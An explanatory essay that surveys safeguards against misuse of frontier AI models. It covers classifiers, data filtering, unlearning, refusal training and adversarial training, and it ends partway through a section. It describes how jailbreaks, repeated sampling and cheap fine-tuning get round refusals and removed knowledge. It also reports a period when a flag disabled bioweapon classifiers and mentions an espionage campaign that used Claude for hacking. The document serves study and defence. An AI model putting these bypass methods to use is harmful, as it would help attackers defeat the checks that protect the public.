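# How mature are the techniques for preventing misuse of frontier AI models?

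## What misuse safeguards are and how their maturity can be judged

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to make it harder for people to deliberately cause serious harm with their models. They can be technical, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, or procedural, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. A model going wrong on its own, for example by deleting files it wasn't asked to delete, is a separate problem, though some of the same tools help with both.

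Frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have the most elaborate safeguards. Their developers worry most about weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Safeguards are separate enough from the model that a company can offer one model with two sets of them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does this with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

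Blocking every dangerous topic would be easy, but it would also obstruct a lot of useful work, because much of the knowledge involved is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. When a safeguard mistakenly blocks or flags a harmless request, such as one from a vaccine researcher, the error is called a false positive. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a block was a mistake. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that in 2026 Anthropic shut down work by several scientists without being able to determine whether their research was legitimate.

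### The path of one request

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. If someone asks such a model for help with a biological weapon, every message passes through equipment that the developer controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes most of the points at which the developer could step in.

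The first check comes at sign-up, when the developer can ask for proof of identity, refuse service in some regions, or recognise someone it has already banned. A second check limits what the new account can use, since the developer can reserve its strongest capabilities for vetted users.

Once the person sends the request, a safety classifier can scan it and block it. The classifier is a separate automated system that scores text for harmfulness. Some developers instead pass flagged requests to a less capable model. If the request gets through, it reaches the main model. Months earlier, the developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge. It may also have trained the model to refuse.

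If the model starts to answer anyway, the developer can still stop it. Small classifiers called probes monitor the model's internal computations as it works, and other classifiers score the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If the model can use tools, the developer can also require a human's approval before the model runs code or opens a database.

The last safeguard is reviewing logs after the conversation. Automated monitoring can search stored conversations for patterns that the live checks missed, and human reviewers can read what it flags. The company can then ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. The person may already have the answer by then, so log review mainly limits what they can do next. It also helps the developer repair the earlier checks, which is how Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its investigators' work.

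A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. One jailbreak may produce only a single rude paragraph, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology. Studies use different cut-offs for "most", so a claim to have found a universal jailbreak, or to have found none, means little without the cut-off. Anthropic has pointed out that developers and governments also have no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is.

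Nearly all of these checkpoints are absent for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. There is no sign-up or log, and the person running the model can leave out the classifiers. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that retraining on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse.

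### Why layers help less than they seem to

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers layer several, a strategy called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from some 30 countries, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. The last slice is society's ability to resist and recover from harm, which is outside the developer's control.

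If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their failures are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, ten succeed.

But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. The correct figure for each later layer is the share it misses of the requests that got past the earlier ones. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If whatever defeats the first layer also defeats the other two, the extra layers add nothing and the total is 10%. In that case 1,000 out of 10,000 requests succeed instead of ten, even though each layer scores the same when tested alone.

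The layers' failures are likely to be correlated. Developers often build the layers from similar examples and similar written definitions of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. Dual use makes this worse, because the classifier, the model and the person reading the logs may all mistake a weapons request that closely resembles vaccine research for legitimate work. Attackers also deliberately look for requests that every layer misses. Even the 10% figure assumes a fixed mix of requests, but an attacker who has learned which requests fall in that 10% can send only those.

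An ordinary technical fault can also disable several layers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software flag meant for internal use switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of suspicious traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors had no screening able to stop a would-be attacker. The three layers would therefore have done little to prevent misuse during those eleven months, though Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it later searched the transcripts.

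### How much is at stake

Safeguards matter only to the extent that an unguarded model would help someone do harm. That help is usually measured as uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. The best public experiment on uplift in biology found little of it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants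 the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get through more steps of each task before stalling. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and one large enough to matter to a biosecurity official.

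The trial was too small to answer its question because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case.

In August 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Fable 5, released two months earlier, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology, meaning "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". For that reason, it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the evidence. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered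 fungus. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outscored all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a separate exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, five three-person teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

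Both findings can be true, because they concern different models, people and work. A model can plausibly save an expert team weeks of planning and still fail to teach an undergraduate sterile technique. The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Fable 5. They were novices working alone, whereas Anthropic is most concerned about well-resourced groups, and its testers found that the model helped users with more expertise more. The trial also scored hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for learning how to handle cells. Anthropic scored written plans and designs, and could not check in a laboratory whether the designs would work.

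The trial is more rigorous, with random assignment and a plan registered in advance, but it is less informative about late 2026. Anthropic's assessment is current, but it relies on small groups, expert ratings and the company's judgement of its own product. Neither study shows what a determined team with a 2026 model could achieve in the laboratory.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. One of these models was Claude Opus 4, which was also in the trial, and Anthropic called its extra protections a precaution. The trial suggests, but does not prove, that the precaution went beyond what the risk from novices using that generation of models required.

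People do try to misuse AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud and surveillance to biology. In an earlier cyber espionage campaign, in 2025, the operators had Claude do much of the hacking. None of the newer operations involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel treats the report as proof that people will attempt misuse, and finds it encouraging that the company caught these cases. The first point is sound, but the second needs care because a list of the cases a company caught doesn't show how many it missed.

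### Five questions about maturity

A safeguard that looks finished in a research paper can still be far from dependable. Five questions help judge a technique's maturity.

1. Is it in production? The technique should be running on real traffic, and on all the traffic that its owner believes it covers. The contractor platforms show how far apart those two can be.
2. Have independent attackers tested it? Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to break it. A developer's own red team knows the system well but may share its builders' blind spots. Outside testers help with that, provided that they report how long they tried and how much access they had.
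3. Is its cost known? Costs include computing power, slower answers, staff time and false positives. A filter that blocks every question about biology would do splendidly on the previous question.
4. Does it hold when attackers adapt? Passing a fixed list of old jailbreaks is much easier than withstanding people who watch what fails and change their approach. In developers' own tests up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found, attackers with ten attempts still got through about half the time. A success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough to produce that, if the attempts are independent.
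5. Do all leading developers use it? Somebody whom one company turns away can go to another.

Engineers have long judged maturity by technology readiness levels, which NASA devised for space hardware. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principles. At levels 5 and 6, a component or prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the complete system has succeeded in actual missions. The first question above corresponds roughly to the top of the scale, and independent testing to the middle. The scale doesn't measure cost or adoption across an industry, and it doesn't allow for a technology falling back after reaching level 9.

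A heat shield that has survived re-entry several times will probably survive it again, because the heat does not change in response to the shield's design. A safeguard has opponents who can easily probe it thousands of times and share what works, so a single success may serve many people. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep measuring safeguards after release, because their effectiveness can degrade as attackers find new ways around them. A classifier can therefore drop from level 9 to something like level 6 even if no one has altered it.

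The model behind the safeguard changes as well. A miss rate that was acceptable for a model that could offer little more than a textbook may be too high for a successor that can do a specialist's work, and a classifier built for short written answers may perform poorly on a model that works through tools for hours. Developers can restore lost protection by retraining classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks, but they then need to test the new version, because the earlier results came from the version it replaced.

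## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that someone who gets past every other safeguard finds little of use. The usual method is pretraining data filtering. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns by predicting the next word across a vast collection of text. Filtering removes dangerous text from that collection beforehand. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) surveys filtering as one of five current safeguard practices. An alternative, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

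### Filtering whole documents

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the process from start to finish. They first chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the domain. They then built six kinds of classifier to recognise text about these weapons, ranging from a simple search for dangerous names to a large model that judged each document against written rules. They had no labelled examples for comparing the classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless documents.

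The large model did best on this test, but running it over an entire training corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, was nearly as accurate, so the team used it to score every document. They removed those scoring above a chosen threshold, replaced them with other text, and trained a new model from scratch to compare with one trained on unfiltered text.

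The filtered model correctly answered 30.8% of a set of weapons-related multiple-choice questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. The filtered model showed no significant loss in harmless science, general knowledge, prose or code. The result is encouraging, but the effect is small because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance.

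When Chen and colleagues combined the small classifier with the large, more accurate one, filtering unexpectedly raised the model's score on the weapons questions slightly. They suspect that their synthetic test documents did not resemble real training text. If so, a developer can't choose a filter by its classifier score alone and has to train models to test how well it works, which is expensive.

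*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a more detailed test the same month. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Their filter starts with a blocklist of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes, and about 92% do. A small classifier can then screen the rest and reject those that look dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For their strictest filter, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, 8.4% of pretraining documents. The discarded documents must have included plenty of harmless biology,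 yet the team saw no notable decline in general ability.

To measure the lost knowledge, the team used WMDP, a public set of harmless questions on topics close to bioweapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model judges each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

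O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of text). After 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters) and 305 million tokens of relevant biology, the filtered models had improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps, often sooner.

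Filtering does not suit every kind of harm. Other groups that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference depends on how much a model has to know to cause the harm. Helping with a virus takes precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any special knowledge.

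It's hard to tell how thoroughly companies filter. When O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how little "filtering" can cover. Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left detection of individual harms for future versions.

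### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if the dangerous part is two sentences in an otherwise useful article. Models can learn from passages that short. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter tokens instead of whole documents.

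The researchers could only afford to train small models, which contain too little knowledge of weapons for its removal to be measurable. They instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. No word-by-word labels existed, so they created them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, such as references to health. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features, or if it was next to such a token and weakly activated one. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that reads a passage in both directions, because words like "virus" can have a medical or a computing meaning depending on context.

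They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

Removal worked better, leaving the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were dropped, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance fell slightly in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

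The model with tokens removed was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knows when training ends, but an attacker does not need 7,000 times the effort to restore the knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests, restoring it took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

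Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but models trained that way did worse in all areas. The largest model tested was also far smaller than frontier models, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

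### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Filtering requires pretraining a model from scratch, so a method that worked on finished models would be far cheaper. Several such methods looked promising in 2024. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model so that dangerous text produces random internal activity while harmless text still produces its usual activity. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activity for dangerous text away from its original pattern. Tamper-resistant training goes further. In TAR, its best-known version, developers simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

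All three methods did poorly in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, so a customer adapting a model for a harmless purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same fine-tuning. The team did not test TAR, because earlier testers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

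*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Every model was vulnerable to at least one, ending above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. The study tested whether refusals survive tampering, so its results are stronger evidence against circuit breaking and TAR than against filtering. The paper also cites a review which found that developers of these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent tests found resistance to several hundred at most.

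This is probably because fine-tuning rarely changes what a model knows. It mostly makes a shallow change that hides the knowledge, and a little more fine-tuning reverses that change.

Suppressing knowledge during pretraining may work better than erasing it afterwards. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to get worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

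| Method | Tokens to restore, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to restore, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At a billion parameters, suppression raised the amount of text needed to about 20 times that for filtering alone. Still, two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen or twenty novels, and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Token filtering had a smaller advantage over document filtering than in Rathi and Radford's own experiment.

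All these counts are far below the 305 million tokens that failed to restore the *Deep Ignorance* models, but the two experiments used different criteria for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which is probably much easier than matching it on expert questions. Until researchers settle on a common test, a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies the level of recovery tested and the amount of text used.

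### Why open-weight models depend on it

Once a model's weights are public, classifiers and refusal training offer little protection, and nobody can recall the copies. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during training is the main safeguard that still hinders attackers, because they would have to add the knowledge themselves, which takes suitable text, computing power and some skill.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models matter. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released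 that February. On the simulated networks, it performed only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI has less confidence in the second comparison, which rests on fewer tests.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag in offensive cyber ability at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag in overall AI ability at four to eight months.

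If the lag stays at this level, safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to a new hacking ability by about half a year. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to find and fix weaknesses. After that, the safeguards restrict only the abilities that open models lack, because attackers can switch to a less protected open model for the rest. Attackers who wait also pay less, since one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

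The lag could easily change, though. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was the strongest open-weight model yet at offensive hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The lag may also differ in biology, since AISI compared models only on cyber tasks.

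### The price of putting knowledge back

Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right text, reasoning that one fine-tuning run of the length O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $50. The estimate may be too low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up when those runs ended, but even ten such runs would cost only about $500.

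Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, also ran their own experiment on protein models. These models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a language model learns from words, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually release them openly and already prefer filtering as a safeguard. For example, the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, left out data on many viruses.

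The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Predictions worsened mostly for the family that includes HIV and barely worsened for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, which cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose steeply with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in a much larger model, but nobody has published a test of this at frontier scale.

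Obtaining the training text may be the harder part of restoring removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. This argument is weaker for protein models, because viral sequences are in public databases, and against well-funded groups with their own biologists.

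O'Brien (2026), who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and should have stressed that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. O'Brien worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution. Moonshot says it filtered training data for a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit its hacking ability, but O'Brien considers the results on the company's own tests weak.

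### Users who need the knowledge

An effective filter also deprives vaccine researchers and security engineers of knowledge. For a company that hosts its model, the simplest solution is to keep two versions. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, made by training the filtered model further on the text that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a library of sensitive papers.

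Separate versions multiply the cost of training and running models, especially if virologists, nuclear physicists and security engineers each need a different one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) instead proposes a single network with a small added module for each sensitive subject. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer can then remove the module for the public and keep it for approved virologists.

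In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. One training run replaced five, and the results were similar for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Models with a module removed also resisted fine-tuning better than models that had been trained to forget the subject, but Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens and expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method earlier, found that what the model learned from dangerous text the labels had missed still went mostly into the removable part of the network, whereas a filter would have let that text train the whole model.

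*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous knowledge in the model, because removing it can damage what the model knows about related subjects. The method puts a marker in front of hazardous sentences during training and then teaches the model to refuse requests for that material. This could suit a hosted model, but it offers much less protection for open-weight models, where the knowledge is still present after someone trains the refusals away.

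None of these replies helps a legitimate researcher who wants to run the full model privately. If the developer publishes it, attackers get it too.

*Position* (2026) warns that the same tools can be used politically, to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model, and that manipulated public data can spread the omissions to other companies' models without those companies knowing. Such abuse would be easier to spot if developers disclosed more about what they filter.

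### Facts supplied from outside

A model trained without dangerous information can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

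In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues answered the objection that a model could use a search tool to find the removed information by arguing that a person could use the same tool without the model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had abandoned this argument as a product of the chatbot era. Someone who can already program still gains enormously from a team of AI agents that programs all day, and an agent that reads dangerous papers could likewise do more with them than many people who found them could.

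A reader of O'Brien's work argued that a model that understands general chemistry and reasons well might work out the missing knowledge for itself, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to weaken its chemistry or its reasoning. The models in these experiments were too weak to test this. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

On a hosted model, filtering can still help the other safeguards. A model that has to look up a fact or reason its way to it gives classifiers more to detect, as Rathi and Radford point out. This benefit depends largely on the classifier, so it doesn't extend to open-weight models. Those need a safeguard that stops them from using dangerous knowledge in their context. O'Brien thinks this will take new science, because scaling up the known techniques won't be enough.

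## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests but does not remove the model's knowledge. Developers have relied on it since the early chatbots, partly because it adds little running cost. The model declines requests itself, so no separate system has to check them.

### From examples to written rules

A freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse harmful requests and may give instructions for making a bomb if asked. Developers change this in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They first collect harmful requests, pair each one with a suitable refusal, and train the model to imitate the refusals.

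Written examples only cover the cases someone thought of, so developers next use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first the scores came from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Collecting these preferences takes a lot of human labour, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers increasingly have an AI model judge the answers against written principles, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method.

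Early refusal training helped, but users could quickly get around it. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* reports that OpenAI spent six months on the safety of GPT-4 and cut its rule-breaking responses by 82%, yet users jailbroke it within 24 hours of its release.

### Reasoning about the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blamed such failures on two features of the training. Models had to answer instantly, even when a request was borderline. They also had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples, because they never saw the written policy that guided the labelling.

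Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the policy directly. It requires a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful and gives it safety-related requests along with the relevant part of the policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a second model that can also see the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows, again using a scorer that can see the policy.

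OpenAI's first model trained this way was o1. In an example OpenAI published, o1 decodes a disguised request, infers that the user wants to hide payments from the police, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, although improving one usually worsens the other.

Unsafe behaviour can persist after a model is trained to refuse. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on other models' written reasoning about safety policies. The trained models learned to reason about safety but sometimes gave a harmful answer anyway. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the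 time. Judged by the model's internal activity, the unsafe answers were also more like those of the original model. Picking whichever of the eight answers least resembled the original model's cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three public tests, but it also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

OpenAI trains far larger models on their own reasoning, so these figures may not apply to them. Inconsistent refusals would matter in any model, though, because a user can ask again. If a model refuses a request half the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries eight times has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once.

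### Safe completions

A model that can only comply or refuse handles dual-use requests badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates this with o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. o3 gave full specifications when asked in neutral engineering language how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but flatly refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise, rather than how dangerous the answer would be.

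Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is. Under OpenAI's rewritten policy on wrongdoing, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier, for instance by troubleshooting a procedure. A broad overview is usually acceptable, unless the user has said outright that they want to hurt someone. The model first learns to choose between answering in full, giving high-level guidance without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives.

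Reinforcement learning then refines that choice. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

In a made-up example, a complete but dangerously detailed answer to a dual-use question scores *h* = 1 for helpfulness and *s* = 0 for safety, so it gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 it gets 0.1. A safe overview with *h* = 0.6 gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. Useful alternatives and clear reasons also count as help, so a refusal can still score well when no part of the request is safe to answer.

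OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 10 percentage points on malicious prompts and 9 on dual-use ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

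These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in that. In this pair, safe completions made the model safer on dual-use prompts but not on malicious ones, and slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The two versions were equally safe on the biology prompts. Helpfulness improved more than safety. The average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%.

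Most of the ten-point gain on malicious prompts therefore probably came from other differences between o3 and GPT-5, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models also learn the method better. The matched pair supports a more modest claim, that the model can help more people at roughly the same level of safety and reveals less when it fails. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues the same aim without retraining, by keeping the refusal and steering the model, as it writes, towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

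### Training on known attacks

In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that get past a model's refusals, and the developer trains the model to handle them. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a baseline defence that may miss new kinds of attack and can lead to a repeating cycle of new attacks and new fixes.

OpenAI has automated much of the search for jailbreaks with attacker models, including one called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason to think that Astra had not merely memorised the attacks. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker model that had contributed nothing to the training data. Astra also outperformed earlier models against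 unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns.

The comparison with older models overstates Astra's advantage, however, because OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. A model can also get a perfect score on a fixed list and still be vulnerable to other prompts. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method that rewards safe reasoning, raised a four-billion-parameter open model's score from 84% to 100% on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts, but a model of that size can probably still be jailbroken.

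As models began to operate computers, developers had to train them to refuse actions as well as questions. OpenAI now trains its models in simulated working environments, some of which it builds from real cyber-related traffic. It also gave Astra a second, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky. In that mode, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do.

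### Circuit breakers

In 2024 some researchers hoped that circuit breaking would end the cycle of attackers finding new jailbreaks and developers blocking them. The method retrains a model's internal activity instead of its replies, so in principle the wording of a request should not matter.

In later testing, even harmless fine-tuning removed the protection from O'Brien and colleagues' models. OpenAI now uses separate classifiers to monitor a model's internal activity without changing it.

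### The trained model and the full system

OpenAI's system cards report how the trained model handles biology requests with the other safeguards switched off. The prompts come from red-teaming, real traffic and synthetic data that OpenAI kept out of training.

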